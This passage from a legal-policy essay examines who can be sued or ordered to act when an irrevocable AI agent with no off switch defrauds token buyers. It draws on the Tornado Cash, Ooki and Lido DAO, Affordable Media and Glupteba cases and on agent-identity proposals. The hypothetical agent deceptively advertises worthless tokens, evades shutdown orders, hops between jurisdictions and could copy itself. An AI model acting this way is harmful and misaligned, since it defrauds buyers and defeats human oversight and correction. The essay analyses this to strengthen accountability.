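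Storm's lawyers have asked the judge to set the conviction aside, arguing that failing to stop a crime does not amount to agreeing to help with it, according to DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026). The judge heard the motion in April 2026 but had not decided it by late August, when she scheduled a retrial on the two unresolved charges for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Congress could also change the law. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* mentions a bipartisan bill from February 2026 that would protect developers from prosecution over their code.

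Neither case fits the example agent exactly. Pertsev and Storm kept working on Tornado Cash while they knew that thieves were using it, and Storm made a good deal of money. A deployer might instead walk away on launch day, earn nothing, and hear about the fraud on day 5, when it is too late to act.

But under the Dutch court's reasoning, the missing off switch is no excuse, because the deployer chose to leave it out. A prosecutor would then focus on what the deployer knew before launch. A deployer who had watched the agent advertise worthless tokens in tests and released it anyway would face a serious risk of conviction, while one whose tests had shown nothing unusual would have a much better defence.

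A conviction wouldn't by itself repay the buyers. The Dutch court refused to return a Porsche and about €1.9 million in cryptocurrency to Pertsev, but victims of the thefts would still have to prove their own right to any of it. A civil case would require a lower standard of proof than a criminal one.

### The people who wrote its code

The example agent's deployer may well have started from a free toolkit such as ElizaOS. The buyer could claim that the toolkit's developers were careless, perhaps because they designed its memory in a way that let strangers plant false entries. The developers would reply that they didn't launch this agent, fund it or choose its goal, and that many people use the same code lawfully.

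Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability. That disclaimer may not bind the buyer, who never accepted the licence, but the buyer must still show that the authors owed a duty to a stranger who lost money. However, an author who knew about a planned fraud and adapted the code for it could be liable for helping.

### The companies that keep it running

A supplier is generally liable for aiding a fraud only if the buyer proves that the supplier knew about that particular fraud and gave it substantial help. The host helps, since the agent can't run without a machine. But the host can't read what the enclave contains, and a general suspicion that some customers are dishonest isn't enough to prove knowledge.

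A complaint would change this. Suppose a buyer sends the host convincing evidence on day 10 and the host keeps taking the agent's money until day 40. Of the buyers' $80,000 in losses, $60,000 would come after the host knew. The buyers still couldn't recover the first $20,000, and they could recover nothing if nobody could trace the agent to its machine.

The model provider is a somewhat better target because it receives the agent's questions, which may include drafts of the advertisements. Having the text doesn't prove that anyone there read it or recognised a fraud. The buyer would have a far stronger case if the provider's monitoring flagged the account and its staff left it open. The provider also developed the model, so under AB 316 it couldn't argue that the model acted autonomously.

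American suppliers have other defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects internet services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information somebody else provided. Courts would have to decide how that applies when a program without an owner provided the information, and the protection is weaker for a provider whose own model wrote the advertisement. Storm's lawyers have also pointed to a recent Supreme Court ruling in favour of the internet provider Cox. The Block reports that the court found Cox not responsible for a service that some customers misused for music piracy. It was a copyright case, so it doesn't decide what counts as aiding fraud, but a host or model provider would surely cite it.

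The key-release service checks which program it is serving, but not necessarily what the program is doing. A buyer could argue that after a complaint the service should have refused the agent's next request for keys. If the agent hasn't restarted since the complaint, the service has done nothing further to help it, and the claim fails on causation. Even after a restart, the company running the service could answer that it promised only to check a program's identity for its customers, and made no promise to strangers about the program's honesty. If the service's code runs without a company behind it, the buyer again has no obvious defendant and has to look for the people who govern the service.

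### The people who hold its token

Courts have already dealt with businesses that claim to have no one in charge. Two or more people who carry on a business together for profit can form a general partnership without signing anything or intending to. In California, the partners are jointly and severally liable, as JD Supra's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* explains, so a victim may recover the whole debt from any one of them.

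The first important case concerned Ooki DAO. The company bZeroX ran a trading platform on Ethereum and held administrator keys that let it pause trading, change the code and move customers' deposits. In August 2021 it transferred control to a decentralised autonomous organisation whose members voted with tokens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the platform beyond the reach of the law.

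The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) treats Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, which makes it a "person" that can break commodities law. The CFTC had defined this association as the token holders who had voted, according to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*. Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO, so the judge assumed that the CFTC's allegations were true, though he also considered objections from four outside groups.

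The court ordered Ooki DAO to pay $643,542. CFTC (2023) noted that a separate administrative order had already found the founders liable, as members, for debts arising from the organisation's violations, even though they had given up the keys. Still, the court case was brought by a regulator against an absent defendant, and it doesn't establish that an ordinary token holder has to compensate a customer.

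Private claimants have had partial success. In Sarcuni v. bZx DAO, people who lost cryptocurrency in a theft sued the organisation that later became Ooki DAO. According to Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, another California federal court noted in that case that the organisation's token holders could count as partners.

The defendants in Samuels v. Lido DAO included wealthy investors. Lido runs a service on Ethereum and sold much of its early token supply to venture capital firms. According to Goldman's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, Andrew Samuels later bought some tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss. He sued Lido and four firms over the sale of unregistered securities.

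On 18 November 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue against three of the firms, finding that Samuels had plausibly described Lido as a partnership and those firms as partners. He considered the allegations against Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz easily sufficient, but those against Dragonfly a closer call. The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* wrongly lists a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, among the partners. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that the complaint didn't allege that Robot took part in governance.

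The headline also overstates the result. According to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024), the ruling decided only that Samuels had alleged enough for the case to proceed, and it left the limits of the partnership for a later stage. The latest development in Law360's running list of coverage, *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*, is a law firm's January 2025 request to help lead the case. There is no reported final judgment against the investors.

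The buyer has a weak claim under this theory against holders of the example agent's token, because the token carries no votes and no share of any profit. If buying it made somebody a partner, every victim would be liable for the agent's debts to the others. Spore.fun would be a closer case, because its token holders had votes. A victim could argue that those voters helped run a business, but would still have to show that they were carrying it on together for profit.

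### What European law adds

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is due to apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The buyer's claim fails because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If the example agent had sold an app that wiped a customer's family photographs, that customer might have a claim.

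The directive then makes it harder for some defendants to escape and easier for others:

- It excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such code into a commercial product is liable for defects in it, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.
- Makers of defective components can be liable too, and a component can be a digital service. This might include the model provider if the model itself were defective.
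- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person may be able to claim from an importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative or, failing those, a company that handles storage and delivery. Distributors can become liable if they don't name a responsible party within a month of a request. These rules suit physical goods better than a program that finds its customers on X.
- If no liable party exists, or the liable party is insolvent, member states may use or set up compensation schemes. They don't have to.

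A deployer who gives up control may even gain a defence. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for a defect that probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software, or from missing safety updates, within their control, and control includes the ability to supply updates. The maker of a sealed agent can't supply updates, so it may keep the defence. A customer could answer that an agent nobody can repair was defective from the day it was released. That seems the better argument, but courts have yet to consider it.

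Evidence would also be a problem. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal and presume a defect if it refuses, but the deployer can't disclose a memory that nobody can read. The customer might instead use a rule for cases of excessive technical difficulty, which lets a court presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Somebody who released an agent purely as art could argue that the directive doesn't apply because there was no commercial activity.

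In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. The proposal might have helped a defrauded buyer prove a case under national law, but only against a defendant the buyer could name.

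### Does accountability evaporate?

Hu and Rong argue that accountability "systematically evaporates" through the layers an agent runs on. Cable owners aren't responsible for internet traffic, just as highway authorities aren't responsible for where drivers go. Validators, hosts and chip makers can similarly argue that they don't judge, or can't see, what an agent does. The agent itself, at the top, can't be sued.

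They build on the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because no human may have intended, foreseen or controlled what such a machine does. Later writers divided this into several gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, nobody who will take charge in future, or nobody who is legally liable. The buyer's $1,000 depends on the last of these. Courts routinely make people pay without blaming them, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake, so a victim can be compensated even when nobody is to blame.

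Hu and Rong also leave out the deployer, who isn't one of their layers. A cable owner may have a good excuse, but it doesn't excuse the person who deployed the agent. Suppliers also lose the excuse of ignorance once they receive a credible complaint. Ayres and Balkin are more persuasive here, because somebody designed and released the program, and a court can judge that decision by an objective standard.

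Their approach still leaves some buyers unable to recover their losses. Suppose an honest deployer tests the agent thoroughly, but an unforeseeable error later leads it to conclude that its token is valuable. No one has committed fraud or been careless, and strict liability doesn't cover the loss. Legislators could close this gap by making deployers liable without fault for financial losses, but this would discourage some useful agents.

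Qu and colleagues suggest that anyone who materially enables or benefits from an agent's deployment should keep some liability, especially if required safeguards are missing. Unless liability also depends on what a company knew, this could cover almost every company in the chain. They also point out that an agent that copies and rewrites itself may drift so far from its original design that it becomes difficult to trace a harm to the agent's author. The example agent doesn't copy or rewrite itself, so its deployer couldn't use that excuse.

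Many of the other obstacles are practical. An unknown deployer may be fully liable in law, and one who lives abroad may owe damages under a judgment that no local court will enforce. If the deployer has died, the buyer may have a claim against the estate. A known deployer who can't override the agent is the easiest of the four for a buyer to deal with, because that person can still pay damages. Losing control of the agent therefore needn't create a gap in compensation.

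When people can be found, borders may matter less than Hu and Rong suggest. They list territorial jurisdiction among the reasons existing law falls short, because an agent can operate on networks that belong to no country. The judge in the Ooki case found that the court had jurisdiction partly because the founders had acted for the organisation from within the United States and token holders had voted there.

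Expected recovery depends on these obstacles together. If L is the loss, f the chance of finding a defendant, w the chance of winning once the defendant is known, and c the chance of collecting after winning, it is

L × f × w × c

By day 40 the buyers have lost $80,000. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance of finding the deployer, a 50 per cent chance of winning in court if they do, and a 50 per cent chance of collecting in full if they win. Their expected recovery is $4,000. A reform that guaranteed they would win would raise this to $8,000, while one that guaranteed they could find the deployer would raise it to $20,000. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why better liability rules do little for victims of an anonymous deployer, and why some proposals would require every agent to have a named principal.

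Lawyers' fees come out of whatever the buyers recover. If 80 people had each lost $1,000 and the case cost $60,000 to bring, paying for it themselves would make financial sense only if their chance of recovering the full $80,000 was above 75 per cent.

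## What can a court order when nobody is able to comply?

Buyers who are losing $2,000 a day to the example agent would rather have a judge stop it than sue for damages later. The usual way is an injunction, a court order requiring a person to do something or stop doing it. If the person disobeys, the judge can find them in civil contempt and fine or jail them until they comply. This works only if the person is able to obey. The example agent's deployer kept no key, so they couldn't carry out an order to shut it down, even under threat of fines or jail.

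### A trust built to defeat court orders

American courts accept impossibility as a defence to civil contempt, and people were trying to exploit it long before AI agents existed. Judge Wiggins (1999), in *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC*, describes how Denyse and Michael Anderson sold $5,000 investments in late-night television commercials, promising a 50 per cent return within 90 days. The scheme paid early investors with money from later ones. The Andersons' company may have raised $13 million or more, and it kept an estimated $6.3 million in commissions.

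In 1995 the couple had set up an irrevocable trust in the Cook Islands, with themselves and a local company, AsiaCiti, as trustees. Under its terms, a court order against the money counted as an "event of duress", which automatically removed the Andersons as trustees and left AsiaCiti in charge. In April 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued them, and a judge ordered them to bring the money back to the United States. They faxed AsiaCiti to ask for it, but AsiaCiti removed them as trustees and refused. They told the judge that they could do no more, and in June he sent them to jail.

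The appeal court upheld the contempt finding because the Andersons still controlled the trust. They were also its "protectors", which let them certify that no event of duress had occurred. When the FTC revealed this, they immediately tried to resign. They had also obtained more than $1 million from the trust to pay their taxes.

Wiggins doubted that people who deliberately make themselves unable to obey should have a defence, but left that question for another case. Under his ruling, once the other side has shown that a defendant broke a clear order, the defendant must explain "categorically and in detail" why compliance is impossible. The burden is especially high for someone who set up a trust like this one. The same appeal court, the Ninth Circuit (2017), still put the burden on the defendant in a later case. It rejected a claim of impossibility from Villwock, who could have complied by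 using a monitor approved by the FTC.

### How far the comparison reaches

The example agent's deployer really gave up control, which the Andersons only pretended to do, and may be able to prove it. Builders normally use the attestation and the published program to reassure depositors, but these would also be good evidence that the deployer cannot control the agent.

A judge would still look for something like the protector's position, such as the timed release of passwords that TEE_HEE_HE had, or a hosting account in the deployer's name. The attestation covers only what the program allows, so it can't show whether the deployer could cancel the machine's rental. Wiggins found it hard to believe that a rational person would send millions of dollars abroad and keep no control over them. A judge would find it just as hard to believe a deployer who put $250,000 in a sealed wallet, although some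 people apparently do intend to release agents without expecting anything back.

A judge can also order something less than a shutdown, such as disclosure. The Andersons were in contempt partly because they had failed to account for the trust's assets, a separate duty from returning them. The deployer could tell the court which company rents out the machine, which provider answers the agent's questions and which service releases its keys. Lacking a key doesn't excuse the deployer from disclosing this information, which could be very useful to responders who haven't found the machine.

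If the deployer tells the court everything and really has kept no power over the agent, jail has no coercive purpose. Wiggins quotes the Supreme Court's view that where compliance is impossible, nobody has any reason to proceed with civil contempt. The Andersons' judge ordered their release after 188 days, though he found they were still in contempt. Jailing the example agent's deployer for 188 days would not stop its buyers from losing another $376,000 in that time.

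A court could decide the question that Wiggins left open and rule that self-created impossibility is no defence. That might deter the next deployer, but it wouldn't stop this agent. If the wrong is launching an agent that nobody can halt, it makes more sense to punish the launch, or award damages for it, than to jail somebody for disobeying a later order. An injunction works far better before launch, while the deployer can still stop the agent.

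### Sanctions on code that nobody controls

The US Treasury tried to act directly against code. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can block property in which a foreign national has an interest, which makes it illegal for Americans to deal with that property. In August 2022 OFAC imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, the smart contracts that Alexey Pertsev and Roman Storm had helped develop, because North Korean hackers were using them to launder stolen cryptocurrency. The sanctions covered a website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. Three months later OFAC replaced this list with one of 53 Ethereum addresses, and described Tornado Cash as an entity organised through its token holders.

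At least 20 of the contracts were outside anyone's control, including the pools that mix users' deposits. The developers could originally change the pools, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

The pools therefore kept running after the sanctions, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. The people who stopped using the pools were presumably the law-abiding ones. Six users sued in Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury. One had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him.

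Judge Willett (2024), writing for a federal appeal court in *Van Loon v. TREA*, ruled for the users. The 1977 sanctions law applies to "property", which he took to mean something a person can own. Owners can normally keep other people out of their property, which nobody can do with the pools.

The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services. Willett answered that even contracts and services must be things somebody can own, and that the pools are neither. A contract needs two parties, and a pool has no second party to accept an offer. A service involves human effort, and he considered the pools a tool for providing one. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine. Willett objected that a vending machine has an owner who can restock, move or unplug it, whereas Tornado Cash could not "unplug" the pools even if it wanted to keep the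 North Koreans out.

Willett acknowledged that, under his reading, some uncontrollable technology cannot be sanctioned, and said that only Congress could change that. He did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity that OFAC could sanction.

The case went back to the trial judge with instructions to rule for the users. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* reports that on 18 March 2025 the Treasury asked him to pause the case while OFAC took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list. OFAC did so three days later (OFAC, 2025). The Treasury then argued that there was nothing left to decide. DL News reports that the users objected. On 28 April the judge declared the sanctions unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025).

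The 2020 ceremony thus put the pools beyond the reach of this sanctions law, but it did not protect their developers. The Dutch court had convicted one of them, Pertsev, six months before Willett's ruling.

### Would an agent in an enclave be treated the same way?

Someone can probably comply with an order to stop an agent, because the host can unplug its machine. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* similarly notes that the ruling doesn't seem to apply to a decentralised organisation that still has some control over its network.

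The example agent has several parts, and Willett's test gives different answers for them.

| Part of the example agent | Who can shut others out | Is it property on Willett's reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| The rented machine | The host | Yes |
| $200,000 in stablecoin | The program, which has the key, and the issuer | Yes |
| $50,000 in ether | The program | Probably, since people can own ether even if nobody can reach this wallet |
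| A smart contract that sells the token, if nobody can change it | Nobody | Probably not |

Sanctions also require a foreign country or national with an interest in the property. OFAC might struggle to show such an interest for an agent whose deployer is unknown and takes no share of its income. This is much easier when somebody is in charge. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Digital Asset Exchange Enabling the Iranian Regime* announces sanctions on BitBank, a digital asset venture that the Iranian financier Babak Zanjani controls.

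If OFAC could meet this requirement, sanctions would disrupt the example agent far more than they disrupted the pools. The pools need only Ethereum to keep running, while the agent needs a host, a model provider and a social media account. American companies would generally have to stop supplying these.

### Orders that need no cooperative defendant

Courts can also proceed against a thing instead of a person (a proceeding *in rem*). In a civil forfeiture, the US government sues the property, gives public notice and takes ownership if it proves a link to crime and nobody shows a better claim. It doesn't have to find the deployer. The government uses forfeiture against cryptocurrency, though sometimes less than reported. Thompson (2026), in *US Iran Crypto Seizure Claim Lacks $1B Official Evidence*, examined reports of a plan to seize $1 billion linked to Iran and found official confirmation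 of only one $61 million forfeiture case and some sanctions.

Winning a forfeiture case makes the government the owner of the money but doesn't give it the key. The stablecoin issuer could freeze the example agent's $200,000 in stablecoins and might be able to issue replacement tokens to the government. The government would also own the $50,000 in ether but couldn't move it. The judgment would at least settle whose money it was if somebody later got hold of the key.

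Servers and internet domains are easier to seize because a company somewhere controls them. In March 2026, US investigators executed seizure warrants against domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure belonging to four botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that follow commands sent from elsewhere (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Two months later, Canadian police arrested a man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running one of the four (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Such an arrest can prevent an operator from rebuilding a botnet, but arresting the example agent's deployer would have no effect on the agent.

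Plaintiffs can also turn to an agent's suppliers, such as the company that hosts it. In US federal courts, an injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knows about the order and actively helps the defendant break it. If the agent has no owner, its host may not be helping any defendant, so the injunction may not bind the host. A plaintiff could sue the host directly, or ask the court for permission to request help from companies that have done nothing wrong.

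### How Google took down Glupteba

Google used such requests against Glupteba, a botnet that stole personal information, displayed advertisements, mined cryptocurrency and disguised the source of other people's internet traffic. Judge Cote (2022) explains in *Google LLC v. Starovikov* that Glupteba was unusually hard to disrupt because its malware looked for the address of its command server in transactions by particular accounts on the Bitcoin blockchain. The malware on an ordinary botnet contains that address, so taking the server offline disables the network. If somebody took Glupteba's servers down, the operators could set up new ones and publish their addresses in another transaction, which nobody could erase.

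Google sued two named Russians and 15 unknown people on 2 December 2021. Five days later the court issued a temporary order that let Google ask the companies serving Glupteba's domains and internet addresses to make reasonable efforts to disrupt it. The court also let Google notify the defendants by email and text message. Nobody came to court to object, and on 16 December the court extended the order. Google got the servers taken offline, but it said the defendants soon set up new ones.

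The two named defendants, Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov, then hired a New York lawyer and contested the case. They had no international passports, so Google could question them only in Russia, Belarus or Kazakhstan. Cote suspected that they wanted Google's evidence to get around its defences. In September 2022 they offered to hand over the private keys to the botnet's Bitcoin accounts for $1 million each, plus $110,000 in legal fees and a promise that Google would not report them to the police. Google called the offer extortionate and reported it to the police.

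In November Cote ruled against the defendants by default because they had misled the court and withheld evidence. She also ordered them and their lawyer to pay Google's legal fees, according to Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet*.

By then Glupteba had already come back. The security company Nozomi Networks analysed more than 1,500 samples of the malware and searched the whole Bitcoin blockchain. SecurityWeek reports that Nozomi found the campaign Google had attacked stopped after about two months, probably because of Google's actions, and that the criminals took six months to build a new one. The new campaign began in June 2022 and was much larger. The Hacker News' *Glupteba Botnet* (2022) reports that it used more than a dozen Bitcoin addresses, where earlier campaigns had used one or two, and ten times as many command servers hidden on the anonymity network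 Tor. Vumetric's *Glupteba Botnet Continues to Thrive Despite Google's Attempts to Disrupt It* (2022) reports that Google conceded the operators were active again on some non-Google platforms and devices, but argued that the publicity made other criminals less willing to work with them.

The takedown still disrupted Glupteba for several months. A six-month pause would save the example agent's buyers about $360,000, more than the agent owns. The pause might also last longer, because Glupteba came back only when its operators rebuilt it, and the example agent has no operator. An agent that could rent new machines and copy itself would be harder to stop than Glupteba, because it could rebuild itself and no court could offer it a settlement or order it to pay anyone's fees.

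### When the host, the money and the victims are in different countries

A court can declare that it has authority over somebody abroad, as Cote's court did with the two Russians, but it can't make them obey without help from a court or police force where they live. Wiggins quotes a legal commentator who observed that courts in places like the Cook Islands typically ignore American demands to return a trust's assets.

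The FTC eventually had to sue the Andersons' trustee in the Cook Islands. According to Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis*, that case ended in December 2002, more than four and a half years after the first American order, when the trustee handed over $1.2 million. This was less than 5 per cent of the $26.6 million the Andersons owed under an American judgment. Harris, in *FTC v. Affordable Media*, writes that nobody ever recovered the trust's assets. Alper Law's account is more likely to be right because it is more specific, but on either account the trust protected most of the money.

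Suppose the example agent's buyers live in Germany, it runs on a machine in Kazakhstan, its stablecoin issuer is American and nobody knows where its deployer is. A German judge can order a shutdown, but the host in Kazakhstan can ignore the order unless a local court or the local police act. Courts are generally more willing to enforce a foreign judgment for money than a foreign injunction. Prosecutors can ask for help under a treaty, if there is one, but this often takes months.

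The buyers would do better to start with the companies that courts can easily reach. X does business in Germany, so a German court could order it to suspend the agent's account, wherever the machine was. An American court could order the issuer to freeze the stablecoin, and the freeze would apply everywhere. This gives the United States a good deal of power over agents that have no other connection with it. One country could also require an issuer to impose a freeze that another country forbids.

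The ether's legal location is harder to determine. To proceed against property, a court normally needs some link between the property and the court's territory, but the record of who has the ether is stored on computers all over the world. English courts have sometimes treated cryptocurrency as located where its owner lives, which doesn't help when a program holds the key and the owner is unknown or doesn't exist.

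A maker can also choose which country an agent's machine is in, much as the Andersons chose the Cook Islands. An agent that can move could switch to another country after each order. If a court needed 60 days to get help abroad and the agent needed one day to rent another machine, the order would usually reach a machine the agent had already left.

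## Should every agent be required to have an accountable person behind it?

If nobody can find the example agent's deployer, the deployer can't be sued by victims or questioned by a judge. To prevent this, some proposals would require every agent to have an accountable principal before launch, someone legally responsible for what it does. The principal wouldn't need the power to stop the agent, so the example agent's deployer, who kept no key, could still register as its principal and pay for the damage later. A stricter rule would require an operator who can step in, which would ban irrevocable agents altogether because they have no operator.

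### How an agent would prove whose it is

If a law of the milder kind had applied when the example agent launched, the deployer would have rented the first machine in their own name and started the enclave, where the program generates its private key. A registrar would then have checked the deployer's passport or company papers and signed a certificate linking that name to the agent's public key, a number anyone can use to check signatures made with the private key. Whenever the agent later opened an account with a supplier, the supplier would send it a random number to sign, then check the signature against the certificate.

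This shows that whoever answered has the key, but not which program is using it, so a careful supplier would also ask for an attestation. TEE_HEE_HE's program put the name of its X account in its attestation, and an agent could put its certificate number in the same place.

Any requirement to name an accountable person should apply at launch, because the deployer of a sealed agent can't add a certificate naming that person afterwards. The law would also have to cover cases where a principal sells the agent, goes bankrupt or dies.

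The companies the agent depends on would have to do the checking. Banks and regulated exchanges would have the least to change. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains that a software agent cannot become a counterparty in traditional finance until somebody opens an account, passes identity checks and settles who is liable. Decentralised finance, by contrast, lets any wallet trade. Hosts, model providers and platforms such as X would need new checks, and a key-release service could refuse keys to a program without a valid certificate. A blockchain checks only signatures, so an agent without a principal could still pay anyone willing to take its money.

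Cutting off every agent without a certificate would be excessive. A program that spends $5 a month on weather data is hardly reason to check someone's passport, so legislators would probably set a threshold, perhaps based on how much an agent spends or how much computing power it rents. Above the threshold, suppliers could refuse new agents without a certificate immediately and give existing ones a few months to find an accountable person.

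### What the technical proposals add

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose that each running instance of an AI system should have an identifier, as each aircraft does. Someone investigating an incident could use it to find out whom to contact. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or company. An agent can have an identifier without that link, just as police can still identify an abandoned car by its serial number.

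*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The agent presents three signed tokens, one identifying the user, one identifying the agent, and one recording what the user has allowed the agent to do. A shop could see that the user had authorised purchases up to $200 and refuse a larger one. The example agent's deployer could sign such a token on launch day, but somebody would have to sign a new one if it expired.

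"Know Your Agent" schemes are named after the know-your-customer rules, which require banks to verify their clients' identities. Gong lists what a market needs to know about an agent's payment, including who authorised it, what limits applied, and how to reconstruct it later. Gong assumes that the legal principal is still a person or an institution, so if an irrevocable agent's deployer were unknown, the market would not know who authorised its payments.

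ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, requires less. Hu and Fangting describe its three registries, which give each agent a portable identity number, a reputation, and a record of checks on its work. Each entry belongs to a blockchain account, and nobody has to reveal who controls that account. The standard could help customers avoid an agent with a bad record, but it wouldn't identify anyone for the example agent's buyers to sue.

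*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026), a single-author internet draft that expired in July 2026, proposes the most demanding design. The operator applies to a regional authority and submits a description of the agent's purpose and a risk assessment. The authority tests the agent, assigns it to one of five risk tiers, and issues a certificate with a field for the operator. The agent must then check in regularly, every 24 hours for a simple chatbot and every five minutes for a trading bot. At each check-in, it sends evidence that its protected software is intact and receives a short-lived "liveness token". Once the token expires, other services should stop trusting the agent.

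The authority would also publish a list of quarantined agents every 15 minutes, and cloud companies and internet providers would block them. The example agent's buyers would lose at most about $21 between a decision to list it and the next edition of the list, so nearly all the delay would come from noticing the fraud. Aylward requires every agent to contain an off switch, so no irrevocable agent could get a certificate. One of the sample rules blocks every cryptocurrency transaction, which would stop the example agent from paying its host.

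AIGA is the only one of these designs that sets out in detail what happens when an agent stops complying. It would need authorities, cloud companies and internet providers around the world to cooperate, and would give them a great deal of power over lawful agents.

### Registration, strict liability, bonds and bans

The invented odds from the buyers' lawsuit can also be used to compare rules. The buyers had a 20 per cent chance of finding the deployer, then a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent chance of collecting the $80,000 lost by day 40.

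| Rule | What changes | Buyers' expected recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | Nothing | $4,000 |
| Strict liability for whoever releases an agent | They win if they find the deployer | $8,000 |
| Registration | They always find the deployer | $20,000 |
| Registration and strict liability | Both | $40,000 |
| Both, with an $80,000 bond | The money is already set aside | $80,000 |

These figures apply only if the deployer obeys the rule. Strict liability, which applies without proof of carelessness, needs no register and no checks by suppliers, but it does little about a deployer who is hiding or has no money. A bond avoids this problem because the deployer hands over the money before launch and a known company holds it. Qu and colleagues mention bonds and insurance as duties for an agent with limited legal personality, but a deployer could also post a bond for an agent without legal personality.

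It is hard to decide how large the bond should be. An $80,000 bond covers the example agent's buyers for 40 days, but nobody can guarantee that the fraud will end by then.

Compulsory insurance would put a price on that uncertainty. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of starting to cost buyers $2,000 a day. If somebody can stop it after five days, the loss is $10,000 and the break-even premium is $200 a year. If nobody can stop it, the losses will continue for half the year on average, reaching $365,000 and raising the premium to $7,300. That would add a fifth to the example agent's running costs. An insurer would probably demand an off switch or cap the cover, so compulsory insurance could discourage irrevocable agents without banning them.

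Chaffer (2025), in *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, sketches an automatic version. Agents would lock up special tokens as collateral before risky work, lose some for misconduct, and face a temporary blacklist for repeat offences. A human panel could review disputed penalties. Chaffer calls the idea purely theoretical and doesn't provide for paying the forfeited tokens to victims. The tokens' value would also depend partly on the agent's reputation, so it might collapse after misconduct, when victims needed the money.

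A ban on releasing an agent without an operator aims to limit the loss, not just compensate for it. An operator who stopped the example agent on day 5 would keep the buyers' losses to $10,000. But the operator has to be watching and willing to stop a profitable agent.

### What legislators had done by late 2026

Governments have issued guidance and proposed several laws, but most assume that an agent has an organisation behind it. Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists its recommendations, including human approval for irreversible actions and identity management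 that makes agents traceable. Releasing an irrevocable agent would surely count as an irreversible action. Singapore updated the framework in May to cover third-party agents and systems of several agents, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

China went further towards registration. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a joint policy on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes as the first to treat them as a separate subject of regulation. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that the authorities plan a national platform to assign digital IDs to agents. High-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, filing requirements and product recalls, though a recall works only if somebody can withdraw the agent. Low-risk sectors will regulate themselves.

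In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would let consumers send agents to shop or manage accounts on large platforms through a separate entrance. Companies that provide those agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove them for breaking the rules. Paubox reports that an earlier draft required providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The example agent has no user to represent, so it couldn't use this entrance. But the bill doesn't cover agents that control a browser and pose as an ordinary user, much as TEE_HEE_HE's program did when it took over its X account. It also doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. The bill was still in committee when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it.

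The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in September, would have a federal agency write standards for verifying who built and operates each agent on an organisation's network. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), says that federal agencies and contractors would have to apply the standards when they buy and deploy agents. The standards would only be guidance for everyone else, including the hosts on a decentralised compute market. Several of the bill's supporters, such as Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, sell network security.

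According to Congressman Ted Lieu's office, a third bill would require off switches only for systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. It might cover the example agent's model provider, but not its deployer.

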